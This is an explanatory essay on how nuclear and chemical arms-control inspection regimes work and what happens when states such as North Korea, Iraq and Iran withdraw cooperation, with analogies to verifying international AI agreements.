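# What verification regimes do after the inspected party withdraws cooperation

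## How inspection regimes work and what they depend on

A verification regime is a standing arrangement for checking that the parties to an agreement keep it. In arms control the parties are states, and most of the checking takes place on their own territory. Inspectors therefore depend on the inspected state for visas, transport, keys, and operators willing to stop the machinery while they take inventory. The state can withdraw this cooperation in part, by refusing access to one building, or entirely, by sending every inspector home.

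North Korea and Iran withdrew cooperation from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), Iraq from the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), and Syria from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). These cases are now relevant to agreements on AI. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, describes how states might check each other's compliance with rules on large-scale AI development. Several of the methods it describes need access to chips, data centres and staff, which a government could grant and later refuse.

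An inspected party withdraws cooperation when it ends or reduces the access it owes, whether or not it leaves the agreement. Access denial is a narrower case in which the party refuses inspectors a site, person, record or visa they are entitled to, while the agreement stays in force. A fallback mechanism is anything the regime or its members then use to gather information, punish the party or restore access.

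### From declaration to conclusion

The IAEA runs the oldest of the three systems. In 2024 it applied safeguards in 190 states and carried out more than 3,000 verification activities in the field, Nuclear Engineering International reported. Its authority in each state comes from a safeguards agreement, a treaty that lets the agency verify that the state is not diverting nuclear material to weapons. Safeguards work follows a cycle of declaration, inspection, evaluation and conclusion, and the IAEA defines these parts in its *Safeguards Glossary* (2022).

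A declaration is the state's own account of what it has and where. The first is due within 30 days of the end of the month in which the agreement enters into force. After that, the state reports changes to its stock each month. It also sends the agency the design information for its plants.

Inspectors then compare the reports with the operator's records, and the records with the material itself. The basic sum is called "material unaccounted for", or MUF:

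MUF = (P_B + X − Y) − P_E

P_B is the stock at the start of the period, X is what came in, Y is what went out, and P_E is the stock found at the end. If the material is in countable pieces, such as fuel assemblies, any result other than zero needs an explanation. At a plant that handles powder or gas, the result is almost never exactly zero because every measurement has some error, so the agency tests whether the difference is larger than those errors can explain.

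Inspectors seldom measure everything. From N similar containers they draw a sample of

n = N × (1 − β^(1/D))

where β is the accepted chance of missing a diversion and D is the smallest number of containers a state would have to empty to obtain the amount of concern. Suppose there are 100 containers with 5 kg of uranium-235 in each, and the amount of concern is 25 kg. The state would have to empty five. Inspectors who want a 90% chance of picking at least one of the five must check 37 containers; for an even chance, 13 will do. This saves a great deal of work, but only if the inspectors choose the containers. If the host chooses them, or closes the building where the five empty ones stand, the formula no longer describes anything.

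In the evaluation, analysts weigh everything the agency knows about the state. The IAEA sorts this information into what the state provides, what the agency's own verification work produces, and other material such as satellite images, trade records and tips from third parties. The first two "make up the great majority" of the information it uses. A state can cut off both, so a regime that loses access has to rely on the third, which had been the smallest part of its evidence.

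Each year the IAEA draws a conclusion for every state with a safeguards agreement in force. When it cannot do the necessary work, it usually draws no conclusion. In its annual report for 2022, the agency noted that it had not implemented safeguards in North Korea and "therefore, could not draw any conclusion". This differs from a non-compliance finding, which is a formal decision by a regime's governing body that a party has broken its obligations. Access denial does not fit neatly into either category. The IAEA counts it as a possible anomaly, a category that covers both signs of diversion and anything else that keeps the agency from reaching a conclusion. It also lists obstacles to access among the methods a state might use to hide a diversion. A denial of access may therefore be an ordinary dispute or part of the offence, and outsiders may be unable to tell which.

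### Declared items and undeclared ones

Inspectors check a declaration for correctness by comparing it with what they find on site. To check it for completeness, they have to look for material and activities the state has not declared, including in places it has not named. Until the early 1990s the IAEA concentrated on correctness. It then found undeclared material and activities in some states with comprehensive safeguards agreements, and in 1993 it began a programme to strengthen safeguards. This led in 1997 to the model for the Additional Protocol, a supplementary treaty under which a state provides more information (on research and equipment manufacture, for example) and gives inspectors access to more places, usually at 24 hours' notice.

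When a state has both a comprehensive safeguards agreement and an additional protocol in force, the IAEA can reach what it calls the broader conclusion, that all nuclear material in the country remains in peaceful activities. For the 46 states that had a comprehensive agreement but no protocol in 2022, the agency's conclusion covered only declared material.

Baker and colleagues divide the AI verification problem the same way. A verifier would have to show that declared uses of large-scale computing follow the rules and that there are no undeclared uses, either in hidden data centres or in known ones whose computing time is not fully accounted for.

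Losing access affects the audit of declared sites and the search for undeclared ones differently. The locations of declared plants are known, so outsiders can still watch their roofs and roads, but they can no longer weigh the material inside. The search for undeclared sites has always relied more on outside leads, but without access inspectors lose the means of confirming them. A satellite image may show a suspicious building, but the decisive test is often a cloth swipe of a wall or bench, which someone has to take inside the building. A laboratory can then measure enrichment levels from a particle smaller than a speck of dust, according to an explainer that Georgia Tech republished from The Conversation.

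### Three bodies and the source of their authority

The IAEA's inspection rights come from consent that states give in advance. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, every member without nuclear weapons agrees to accept safeguards and negotiates an agreement with the agency. A state can still decline the inspectors the agency proposes. Routine inspections cover only agreed points within a plant, and the agency must consult the state about a "special inspection" before going further. The agency's secretariat reports to the Board of Governors, a body of 35 member states, which decides whether a state is in non-compliance and can refer it to the UN Security Council.

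UNSCOM had a much harsher origin. After the Gulf War, the UN Security Council's *resolution 687* (1991) created it to inspect Iraq's biological, chemical and missile capabilities, while the IAEA handled the nuclear side. Iraq had to declare its prohibited weapons within 15 days and unconditionally accept their destruction. It accepted these terms three days after the vote, according to UNSCOM's *Chronology of Main Events*. The Commission could inspect whatever Iraq declared and any other site the Commission designated. By its own account in *United Nations Special Commission*, it also had the right to unrestricted radio and satellite communication, and Iraq had to provide free premises under its chairman's exclusive control.

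The Security Council considered the power to designate undeclared sites too sensitive to give to the IAEA. SIPRI's *The United Nations Special Commission and the Iraq Action Team* explains that the agency could act on an undeclared nuclear site only after UNSCOM had designated it. The Council had committed itself to Iraq's sovereignty and wanted its own organ to be responsible for such choices. UNSCOM was a subsidiary organ of the Council and reported to it through the Secretary-General, as Britain's Iraq Inquiry later set out. On paper, UNSCOM depended on the host's consent about as little as an inspectorate can, but its inspectors still worked in a country whose officials and soldiers controlled the roads and gates.

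The OPCW implements a treaty, the Chemical Weapons Convention, which has been in force since 1997. Members declare their chemical weapons and relevant industry and admit inspectors to both. Any member can also request a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a suspected site in another member's territory. The OPCW's Technical Secretariat conducts the inspections and reports to an Executive Council of 41 member states, which answers to the Conference of all members.

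These lines of authority determine who has to act when access stops. At the IAEA and the OPCW, a board of member states must agree that something is wrong before the matter reaches the Security Council. With UNSCOM, the matter was before the Council from the start, and the response depended on whether the permanent members still agreed with one another.

### Continuity of knowledge

Inspectors are absent from most places most of the time, so they need a way to rely on measurements from earlier visits. They do this by maintaining continuity of knowledge, an unbroken record kept with seals, cameras and counts.

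To verify a cylinder of enriched uranium, an inspector checks its identity, weighs it, and measures the enrichment with a radiation detector or sends a sample to a laboratory. The inspector then closes the cylinder with a seal that cannot be opened and refitted without leaving traces. Simple metal seals are used once and returned to the agency for examination. Each fibre-optic seal has a unique signature, which inspectors photograph and compare with a new picture on the next visit, as the IAEA's *Equipment Used in Safeguards* describes. A camera records the room between visits. Within a set interval, the inspector returns to examine the seal and the footage. If both are in order, the original measurement still holds and does not need to be repeated. This saves considerable work, since the IAEA has more than 23,000 seals and over 1,400 cameras in the field.

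Inspectors could trust last month's figure without checking it only because the seal was intact, so they can't rely on that figure once the seal is broken. Seals can break by accident, and the IAEA warns that such an anomaly "does not necessarily indicate that material has been removed". The cylinder may hold what the record says, or less, or something else of the same weight. Only a new measurement can show which. If the result matches the record, inspectors can rely on the record again from that day.

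If a uranium cylinder is missing, inspectors cannot weigh it, and its last recorded entry cannot show whether somebody destroyed the material, moved it or enriched it further. The IAEA had been in roughly this position with Iran's enriched uranium for nearly a year when Al-Monitor (2026) reported on it in June. Old records still have some value because they show how many cylinders to look for and what each should contain, as the former IAEA official Rauf (2025) notes in *Is There a Way to Rebuild IAEA Safeguards in Iran?* The loss of information can be worse for equipment, because inspectors who return to a row of centrifuges can count the machines, but the count will not show what they produced while the cameras were off.

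Some instruments send data directly to the agency's headquarters when no inspectors are on site. This also requires the state's agreement, and the state can cut the connection.

### How much material, and how fast

How long inspectors can be absent before it matters depends on how much nuclear material is involved and how quickly a state could use it. The IAEA measures the amount in significant quantities. One significant quantity is roughly the amount from which the agency cannot rule out that a state could make a nuclear explosive. It allows for losses in manufacture, so it differs from a critical mass. The agency also estimates a conversion time, the time needed to turn a given material into finished metal parts for a bomb. In the table, highly enriched uranium means uranium with at least 20% uranium-235.

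| Starting material | Significant quantity | Conversion time |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 8 kg plutonium, or 25 kg uranium-235 | 7–10 days |
| The same, as oxide or another unirradiated compound | as above | 1–3 weeks |
| The same, in irradiated fuel | as above | 1–3 months |
| Uranium below 20% uranium-235 | 75 kg uranium-235 | 3–12 months |

Conversion times help determine how often inspectors must visit. The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) sets out the agency's goal for highly enriched uranium, which is to detect the diversion of one significant quantity within one month. By the agency's own estimates, a state that removed this material the day after an inspection could finish the metal parts before the next one. Those estimates assume that the state has already built and tested everything else, so most countries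 would need longer.

Breakout time is the time a party needs, after it stops complying, to reach the capability the agreement forbids. Conversion time covers only part of this, because it leaves out transporting the diverted material to the conversion plant, assembling the weapon and any later steps. If other parties need longer than the breakout time to notice the violation, agree on what they have seen and respond, even an accurate warning comes too late to prevent the breakout, though it may still help them prepare.

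Much of the detection depends on national technical means, which are a state's own satellites, sensors and other intelligence used to check another state's compliance. A state can use them without the other's permission, so they are the obvious resource once inspectors have gone. The IAEA can buy commercial satellite images, but it relies on governments to volunteer secret intelligence. A government may withhold its best evidence to protect the source, or share only what suits it. Baker and colleagues include national intelligence among six possible layers of verification for AI. They note that one state may be able to use it alone, and that third parties would find the results harder to verify.

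### What a fallback can be asked to do

After an inspected party withdraws cooperation, a fallback can serve four separate functions. Success at one is little evidence of success at the others, so the question of whether the regime still works has a separate answer for each.

An inspection regime may detect activity, such as a reactor running or trucks leaving a storage site. Attributing a violation requires more, because somebody must connect the activity to a particular party and a particular rule, with evidence that a governing body will accept. Baker and colleagues point out that an agreement can instead treat refusal to cooperate as a procedural violation in itself, or presume from it that the party is hiding a substantive one. The procedural violation is easy to prove because the refusal happens in the open, but proving it doesn't show what the inspectors were kept from seeing. The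 presumption will sometimes be wrong, because a state may have other reasons for keeping foreigners out, such as fear of espionage or attack.

Governments can penalize a party through sanctions, lost privileges or force without any inspectors, as long as they agree or one is willing to act alone. Penalties can make it harder to restore access, the last function, because a party that has already been penalized for refusing has less to lose by refusing again. Inspectors who return can resume measuring from that day, but they may be unable to establish what happened while they were away.

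## Ways of withdrawing cooperation, and what the law says about each

North Korea is the only state that has announced it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and no state has left the Chemical Weapons Convention. Governments that want inspectors to see less usually stay in a treaty and cut access piece by piece. The table lists the main ways of withdrawing cooperation.

| What the party does | Example | Legal position |
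|---|---|---|
| Leaves the treaty | North Korea, 2003 | Lawful if the state follows the exit clause |
| Expels inspectors | Iraq sent home UNSCOM's American staff in November 1997 | A breach while the obligation to admit them is in force |
| Refuses a site, record, person or visa | North Korea kept the IAEA out of two suspected waste sites in 1993 | Usually a breach, but a state may turn down individual inspectors |
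| Removes cameras or seals | Iran took down 27 cameras in June 2022 | Depends on which agreement covers the equipment |
| Admits inspectors but makes a false declaration | Iraq hid its biological weapons programme until 1995 | A breach from the start, though outsiders may not know of it |

Some of these acts are hard to classify. A state has the right under its safeguards agreement to decline inspectors, but if it does so repeatedly and inspections suffer, the IAEA's Director General can take the matter to the Board. In 2023 Iran used this right to bar several of the agency's most experienced inspectors. The IAEA protested, but accepted that the agreement formally permitted this. The 27 cameras are also hard to classify, because Iran had accepted them under the 2015 nuclear deal and not under its safeguards agreement. The United States had left that deal in 2018.

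A false declaration is the least obvious way to withdraw cooperation. A state that leaves a plant off its list keeps inspectors out of that plant without their knowledge, while they continue to work elsewhere. Inspectors were still visiting Iran's declared facilities on 12 June 2025, when the IAEA's Board found the country non-compliant. The finding concerned undeclared locations, where the Board said Iran had cleaned up sites and given inaccurate explanations. The *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, 2026), a collection of treaty documents, includes the text of the resolution.

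### Inspectors who left on their own organisation's orders

UNSCOM's inspectors left Iraq in December 1998 because its chairman, Richard Butler, ordered them out shortly before American and British aircraft began bombing, not because Iraq expelled them, as people often say. Iraq had already withdrawn cooperation by obstructing the inspectors for months. On 31 October it announced that it would stop working with UNSCOM altogether, then backed down under threat of attack. After the inspectors left, Iraq withdrew cooperation again by refusing to let inspectors back in until November 2002.

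The same confusion surrounds Iran. The IAEA stopped its verification work when Israel attacked on 13 June 2025, and by the end of the month had decided to bring all its inspectors home for their safety. Iran's law suspending cooperation came afterwards, on 2 July. The agency stopped work a second time when the United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February 2026, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026).

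A workable test for withdrawal of cooperation is whether inspectors were ready to go in and the party refused them. Iraq's refusal to readmit inspectors meets that test, but their absence during the days of bombing does not. The gap in inspections at Ukraine's Zaporizhzhya nuclear plant in 2022 does not meet it either. Russian troops held the site, and Ukraine's regulator told the IAEA that it had lost control of the nuclear material there. Ukraine still owed the agency access and was asking for inspectors to come, but it could not provide that access.

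### Exit clauses

Article X of the Non-Proliferation Treaty allows a state to leave if it decides that "extraordinary events" related to the treaty's subject have jeopardised its supreme interests. The state must give three months' notice to all other parties and to the UN Security Council, and must describe the events. The treaty gives nobody the power to reject the notice. The Council can still treat the departure as a threat to peace under its general powers, and the three months give it time to do so.

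Article XVI of the Chemical Weapons Convention uses nearly the same formula, with 90 days' notice that must also go to the OPCW's Executive Council. Under the same article, withdrawal does not affect a state's duties under other international law, in particular the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which bans the use of chemical weapons in war. A state that left could therefore shut out the OPCW's inspectors but would gain no right to use the weapons.

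Iraq had no comparable way out in the 1990s, since only the Security Council could end the duties it had imposed.

INFCIRC/153, the IAEA document that serves as the model for comprehensive nuclear safeguards agreements, provides in paragraph 26 that the agreement should remain in force as long as the state is party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The negotiators of the early 1970s designed the agreement to carry out a duty under that treaty, so they let it lapse when that duty ended. Many Latin American agreements also rest on a regional treaty and would survive a state's withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty, as would older agreements that cover particular reactors or supplies.

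A state could therefore build enrichment plants and accumulate material under inspection, give notice, and three months later hold all of it free of comprehensive safeguards. Inspectors keep their full rights during the notice period, which is much longer than the IAEA's conversion time for unirradiated highly enriched uranium, but the period is useful only if the state observes it.

### North Korea's unfinished notice

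North Korea gave notice of withdrawal from the treaty on 12 March 1993, citing a joint American and South Korean military exercise and the IAEA's demand for a special inspection. The withdrawal was due to take effect on 12 June. On 11 June, after talks with the United States, North Korea announced that it was suspending the withdrawal for as long as it considered necessary. On 10 January 2003 it ended the suspension and declared that its withdrawal would take effect the next day, on the grounds that only one day of the notice period remained.

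The treaty has no provision for pausing a notice of withdrawal. General treaty law lets a state revoke a notice before it takes effect, and if North Korea did that in 1993, it needed to start again in 2003 with a new statement of events and a full three months' notice. The purpose of the notice is also an argument against allowing a pause. If a state could pause its notice with one day left, it could remain free to leave at a day's notice for as long as it liked, and the other parties would lose the warning that the notice is meant to give them. North Korea can answer that it openly chose the word "suspend" in a joint statement to which the United States agreed.

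The 2003 declaration can also be read as a new notice of withdrawal that gave the wrong effective date. North Korea would then have left on 10 April 2003, and the dispute would concern only the three months before that. North Korea is still a party today only if the defects made the declaration void.

The other parties to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty have never formally settled whether North Korea's withdrawal was valid. They do not regard it as valid under Article X, according to the Arms Control Association's *Into the Final Week*. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies counts North Korea among the treaty's 191 parties but notes that its withdrawal "remains legally contested". At meetings from 2003 onwards, the chair kept the country's nameplate, so the parties did not have to decide whether to display it.

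Whether North Korea is still a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty determines whether its safeguards agreement lapsed or the country has been breaking it since announcing its withdrawal. The question became less important in 2006, when the Security Council, in resolution 1718, ordered North Korea to comply with the obligations of treaty parties and the terms of its safeguards agreement. That order is binding whether or not the country is still a party, although North Korea has rejected it.

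### Suspending safeguards under attack

Iran suspended cooperation through a law of July 2025 without giving notice of exit. In letters to the IAEA in February 2026, it argued that aggression and continuing threats had made normal safeguards "legally untenable and materially impracticable", and that carrying them out would be inconsistent with its "essential security considerations". It said further cooperation would become possible if the threats ended.

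The agency wanted a report on Iran's enriched uranium, including an estimated 440.9 kg enriched to 60%. This posed a real security problem, because Iran would have had to record where its most sensitive material was while expecting another attack. The attack came less than four weeks after the first letter.

The Director General replied that cooperation "could not be made conditional upon the elimination of perceived threats". The agency holds that Iran cannot suspend the agreement under any circumstances. The model text supports this view, since it allows amendments only if both sides agree, provides for arbitration of disputes, and has no clause letting a state suspend inspections because of war. In June 2026 the IAEA's Board endorsed the agency's position by 21 votes to 3, with 10 abstentions.

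Iran could find better support in general international law. In draft articles completed in 2011, the UN's International Law Commission proposed that a state acting in self-defence may suspend a treaty to the extent that the treaty is incompatible with that defence. But the draft is not binding, and the Commission wrote it for treaties between states, whereas Iran's agreement is with the IAEA, which has not attacked it. Iran would also have to show that each duty it refused was incompatible with defending itself, which is much harder for a research reactor than for a tunnel where enriched uranium is stored.

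Iran's conduct weakens the claim that inspections were impracticable. By late February 2026 it had let inspectors into every undamaged facility at least once, except an unfinished power plant with no nuclear material. It provided neither access nor reports for the damaged facilities. Rubble may explain why inspectors could not enter a tunnel, but it does not explain why Iran filed no reports.

In Ukraine, the agency carried out all its time-critical inspections during the first months of the Russian invasion, except those at Zaporizhzhya. The data link from Chornobyl failed, but technicians restored it by satellite after two months. This shows that war alone need not stop safeguards. It answers Iran's security argument less well, because Ukraine wanted the inspectors there and had less reason to fear that their findings would guide an attack.

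The IAEA has the stronger case on the text. Iran's security concern is a good reason to change how inspections work, and the agency partly accepted this. It offered to examine a new enrichment plant's design at an office in Tehran instead of at the site, and in September 2025 the two sides signed an agreement in Cairo on procedures for all declared facilities. Iran declared that agreement terminated on 20 November, the day the Board adopted a resolution demanding fuller reports on Iran's uranium.

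The IAEA's reading is awkward because a state that cannot lawfully suspend safeguards can still lawfully leave the treaty. In September 2026 Iranian lawmakers submitted a withdrawal bill to their parliament's Presiding Board, according to Press TV's *Iranian lawmakers push for NPT withdrawal, submit bill to Parliament's Presiding Board* (2026). By 23 November several drafts were awaiting a decision by the authorities, according to RIA Novosti's *Иран подготовил несколько законопроектов о выходе из ДНЯО, заявил депутат* (2026).

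Even if Iran left the Non-Proliferation Treaty, it would still have duties under Security Council resolutions. Six older resolutions came back into force in September 2025 through snapback, a procedure that restored them unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. They require Iran to suspend enrichment and let the IAEA verify the suspension. Iran, Russia and China maintain that the procedure was invalid.

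### Proposals to close the gap

The most authoritative proposals are in resolution 1887, which the Security Council adopted unanimously in 2009. The Council undertook to address any notice of withdrawal "without delay", and affirmed that a state remains responsible for violations it committed before leaving. It urged exporters to make buyers agree that safeguards on supplied material and equipment would continue if the buyer's safeguards agreement ended. It also encouraged exporters to reserve the right to demand the return of their goods and any plutonium or enriched uranium made with them.

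These are mostly recommendations, and the Council's promise to address a notice does not commit it to any particular response. Export conditions also cover only what a state has imported openly. They could apply to Iran's Bushehr power plant, which Russia built, but not to the centrifuges at Natanz, which Iran developed from black-market designs. Returning equipment is harder still, because a supplier cannot ship a used power reactor home, and removing even its fuel requires the cooperation of the state that has just left.

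Pierre Goldschmidt, a former head of safeguards at the IAEA, has proposed a broader rule. The Security Council would decide in advance, in a binding resolution, that safeguards continue in any state that leaves the treaty after a non-compliance finding, including at home-built plants. Many states without nuclear weapons object to new conditions on their Article X right to withdraw, particularly while the nuclear powers keep their arsenals. Writing the rule into the treaty would take a majority of all parties, including all five recognised nuclear powers, and would bind only the states that ratified it. North Korea's case suggests that a Council order may not be enough to restore inspections. The Council has ordered it to follow its safeguards agreement since 2006, but inspectors have not returned.

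Parties can also discuss withdrawal at the treaty's review conferences, normally held every five years. The Vienna Group of Ten's *Addressing "Vienna issues"* (2024), a joint paper submitted by eleven countries including Australia, Canada and Sweden, covers discouraging withdrawal, among other subjects. The United Nations listed measures on withdrawal among the topics for the 2026 conference. *NPT 2026 Draft Outcome Document*, an unsigned and unverified comparison of the first two drafts of that conference's final document, shows that the two-paragraph section on Article X did not change in substance between 6 and 13 May.

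The conference president then cut the text from 93 operative paragraphs in the second revision to 45 in the third, by Elbahtimy's (2026) count in *One Day To Go*. Withdrawal was not among the five themes of the last draft, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026), and the paragraph on North Korea was also gone. The president never put that draft to a decision. *The Anatomy of a Gridlock* (Elbahtimy, 2026) reports that the United States and Iran were still divided over a paragraph on Iran's non-compliance, and that many of the treaty's usual supporters had lost interest in such a diluted text. The conference closed on 22 May without adopting any of the proposals on withdrawal, and the next conference is due in 2031.

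## Monitoring from outside the country: North Korea

North Korea has admitted no IAEA inspectors since April 2009, so the agency has followed the country's nuclear programme from outside, mainly through satellite images. It can interpret those images largely because its inspectors worked in the country, on and off, between 1992 and 2009 and learned what each building is for, though the oldest gap in its knowledge also dates from that period.

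### Plutonium that did not match the declaration

On 4 May 1992, weeks after its safeguards agreement took effect, North Korea sent the IAEA its first declaration. The declaration listed a single reprocessing campaign, in 1990 at Yongbyon, the country's main nuclear site. Reprocessing means dissolving used reactor fuel and extracting the plutonium, which leaves radioactive waste. North Korea showed the inspectors some of the plutonium and some of the waste.

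The inspectors took samples of the plutonium and the waste. Plutonium is a mix of isotopes whose proportions depend on how long the fuel stayed in the reactor, so plutonium and waste from the same batch should match. Americium also builds up in plutonium after purification, and a laboratory can use the amount to estimate when the purification took place. The IAEA's *Application des garanties en République populaire démocratique de Corée* (2011) reports that, after six inspections, the agency concluded that the plutonium and the waste did not come from the same fuel or the same reprocessing run. North Korea had therefore separated more plutonium than it had declared.

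The samples could not show how much more plutonium North Korea had produced than it had declared. *Implementation of the Agreement between the Agency and the Democratic People's Republic* (IAEA, 1994) reports that two years later the agency still could not tell whether the total was grams or kilograms. The agency believed that two undeclared sites at Yongbyon held waste that might settle the question, and on 9 February 1993 it had requested a special inspection of both. North Korea replied that the sites were military and contained nothing nuclear. On 1 April 1993 the IAEA's Board found the country non-compliant and referred it to the Security Council.

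Inspectors could also reconstruct the past from the fuel in a small reactor at Yongbyon. North Korea maintained that this was the original load, from the mid-1980s. If so, the rods would show many years of use. They would show less if operators had secretly replaced the core, in which case the missing load could have been reprocessed. Rods near the centre of a core burn faster than those at the edge, so inspectors needed to pick particular rods as they came out, record where each had been, and lock them away for later measurement. The IAEA had explained this to North Korea in February 1993.

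North Korea started unloading on 7 May 1994 without these measures. Later that month, an IAEA team spent three days in the country trying to agree on a procedure, and warned that at the current pace the chance to preserve the evidence would be gone within days. The agency then offered three ways to continue unloading that would have preserved what was left. North Korea accepted none of them and emptied the reactor by 21 June, while inspectors were in the country. The agency called the result irreversible. All of the more than 8,000 rods were still on site, in a pond where inspectors could count and seal them, but nobody could reliably reconstruct the core from them.

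The agency was more successful in resolving a gap in its monitoring of the reprocessing plant. Its cameras there had stopped for periods between February 1993 and March 1994, and inspectors found broken seals. They took samples and measured gamma radiation at selected points, looking for the residue that recent reprocessing would have left in the equipment. The early results showed no sign of it. Inspectors can therefore sometimes work out afterwards what happened during a gap, if the activity leaves physical traces and the state lets them take measurements.

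### The freeze and two expulsions

In October 1994 the United States and North Korea signed the Agreed Framework, under which North Korea would freeze five facilities, including the small reactor, the reprocessing plant and two larger unfinished reactors, and receive two power reactors of another type. IAEA inspectors stayed at Yongbyon continuously to monitor the freeze. North Korea refused to let them take samples and sent no accounting reports for the frozen plants. The inspectors made no progress on the question from 1992, but they could still confirm that the plants stood idle, and the IAEA later reported that no further reprocessing took place at the reprocessing plant between 1994 and 2002.

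The freeze covered plutonium, one of two routes to a bomb. The other is to enrich uranium in centrifuges, which spin uranium gas to concentrate the lighter isotope. In October 2002 the US government announced that North Korean officials had acknowledged an enrichment programme, but North Korea later disputed this. The IAEA's inspectors had not found one in ten years of work in the country. Some of the best evidence came from Libya, which gave up its weapons programme in 2003 and disclosed three cylinders of uranium gas. The agency traced all three through North Korea and judged that the uranium in the largest very probably originated there. If so, North Korea must have had an undeclared plant for making the gas before 2001.

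The freeze ended within three weeks. On 12 December 2002 North Korea asked the IAEA to remove its seals and cameras. The agency asked for time to work out which of them ordinary safeguards would still require, and sent a list. The IAEA's *Implementation of Safeguards in the Democratic People's Republic of Korea* (2002) records day by day how North Korean staff cut the seals and disabled the cameras between 21 and 24 December, including those at the pond with the 8,000 rods. The last two inspectors left on 31 December. North Korea said it had reprocessed all the rods by the end of June 2003. The IAEA had known exactly where the rods were. This did not slow the reprocessing, but it gave analysts an upper limit for the plutonium that North Korea could have obtained from them.

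Inspectors returned in July 2007, nine months after North Korea's first nuclear test, under a deal among six governments. They were to confirm that five facilities were shut or sealed, but the arrangement excluded accounting for nuclear material. At the reprocessing plant they found new equipment for turning plutonium oxide into metal, but they never saw the plutonium. After the Security Council condemned a North Korean rocket launch in April 2009, North Korea told the inspectors to leave. They removed their seals, unplugged the cameras and left on 16 April. Nine days later North Korea announced that it was reprocessing again.

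In February 2012 North Korea said it would let the IAEA monitor a moratorium on enrichment at Yongbyon (IAEA 2012), but no inspectors went.

### What satellites can show

The IAEA now relies on commercial satellite images and open sources, including North Korean state media. Its safeguards department also has a team responsible for being ready to return to the country. Member states pay for the images and for a stock of inspection equipment through voluntary contributions. According to the IAEA's *Application of Safeguards in the Democratic People's Republic of Korea* (2024), a return would require a political agreement, a North Korean request and the Board's approval.

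Reactors are the easiest facilities to monitor because they must release heat. In mid-October 2023 the agency saw a strong flow of water leaving the cooling system of a new light-water reactor at Yongbyon, which showed only that the pumps worked. In mid-December, during a cold spell, images showed melted ice in the river and steam over the outflow, which meant the water was warm. The agency concluded that the reactor had reached criticality, meaning a self-sustaining chain reaction. At the older reactor, it counted eleven shutdowns of a few days each in a year, and one of up to 26 days.

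Thermal sensors can detect warm water or a warm roof directly, but many have low resolution. Each thermal pixel from the American Landsat satellites covers a square about 100 metres across, and a large centrifuge hall would fill little more than half of it.

Reprocessing is harder to identify from satellite imagery. The reprocessing plant at Yongbyon gets its heat from a nearby steam plant, whose activity is visible from above. When the steam plant ran intermittently in the summer of 2023, the IAEA considered this consistent with waste treatment or maintenance. Steam accompanies both the early stages of a reprocessing campaign and the later handling of waste, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Imagery Update of Activities at North Korea’s Yongbyon Site* (2025). Analysts have to choose between these explanations using the timing and duration of the steam and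 the reactor's earlier activity.

Centrifuges give off little heat and need no river or chimney, so a centrifuge hall seen from above looks like a long roof with a power supply and some cooling units. Analysts can estimate its capacity from the floor area, but only if they know how closely the machines are spaced. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Suspect Enrichment Facility in the DPRK* shows that newer North Korean halls fit more centrifuges into the same area than the original hall at Kangson, a site near Pyongyang. An analyst who applied Kangson's spacing to a newer building would therefore underestimate the number of centrifuges.

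| Facility | What outsiders can infer | What they cannot establish |
|---|---|---|
| Reactor | Whether it is running, and for how long | Its exact power, and so how much plutonium it has made |
| Reprocessing plant | That some work is under way | Whether staff are separating plutonium, treating waste or doing repairs |
| Centrifuge hall | Its likely purpose and a rough maximum capacity | How many machines it holds, whether they run, and the enrichment level |
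| Uranium mine and mill | That digging and processing continue | How much uranium comes out |
| Nuclear test site | Whether tunnels are open and ready | When a test will come, or what material the bomb will use |

### Hits, misses and a false alarm

On 12 November 2010 North Korea took the American nuclear scientist Siegfried Hecker and two Stanford colleagues to a building in Yongbyon's fuel fabrication plant. They saw two halls full of centrifuges from an observation deck. Hecker had expected a "couple of dozen", according to the Arms Control Association's *N. Korea Reveals Uranium-Enrichment Plant*, but their hosts told them there were 2,000, in six cascades (groups of centrifuges piped together). The hosts also said that construction had begun in April 2009, the month the inspectors left.

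This was a serious miss because the building stood in the middle of the most closely watched nuclear site in the country. Hecker had been inside it in February 2008, when it still housed equipment for making fuel rods. In November 2010, when his hosts showed him the centrifuges, they also showed him the foundations of the light-water reactor, which analysts had already spotted in satellite images. Satellites can see the large pit and round containment vessel of a new reactor, but workers had installed the centrifuges inside an existing building. *A Return Trip to North Korea's Yongbyon Nuclear Complex* (Hecker 2010) concluded that a second plant elsewhere would be difficult to find. The IAEA interviewed Hecker and found that the layout broadly matched a design that a smuggling network had circulated. Without access, it could not confirm that the plant was even operating.

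North Korea did have another plant, at Kangson. Independent analysts publicly named the site in 2018, but others disputed their reading of the images. In August 2024 the IAEA still said only that the complex "shares infrastructure characteristics" with the hall at Yongbyon. The next month North Korean state media published photographs of Kim Jong Un touring a centrifuge hall, which analysts matched to Kangson. By June 2025 Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's Director General, was calling the site "the Kangson enrichment plant".

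The agency had reason to be cautious. In 1998 American officials suspected that there was a nuclear facility under a mountain at Kumch'ang-ni. North Korea let an American team visit in 1999, and the team found empty tunnels. The think tank CSIS cites the episode in *Suspected Uranium Enrichment Building at Yongbyon Complete* (2026) as a warning against calling any North Korean site nuclear before somebody has been inside.

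The best result of outside monitoring so far concerns a new building at Yongbyon. In mid-December 2024 satellites recorded workers digging square holes for the footings of a large building, and by April 2025 a steel frame was up. On 9 June 2025 Grossi told the Board that the agency was monitoring a new building there with dimensions and features similar to Kangson's. CSIS measured it at about 120 by 48 metres, compared with 115 by 52 for the main building at Kangson. In March 2026 Grossi added that the power supply and cooling were also similar and that workers were probably fitting out the interior. He did not call it an enrichment plant, and a month later CSIS noted that no official had yet confirmed its purpose.

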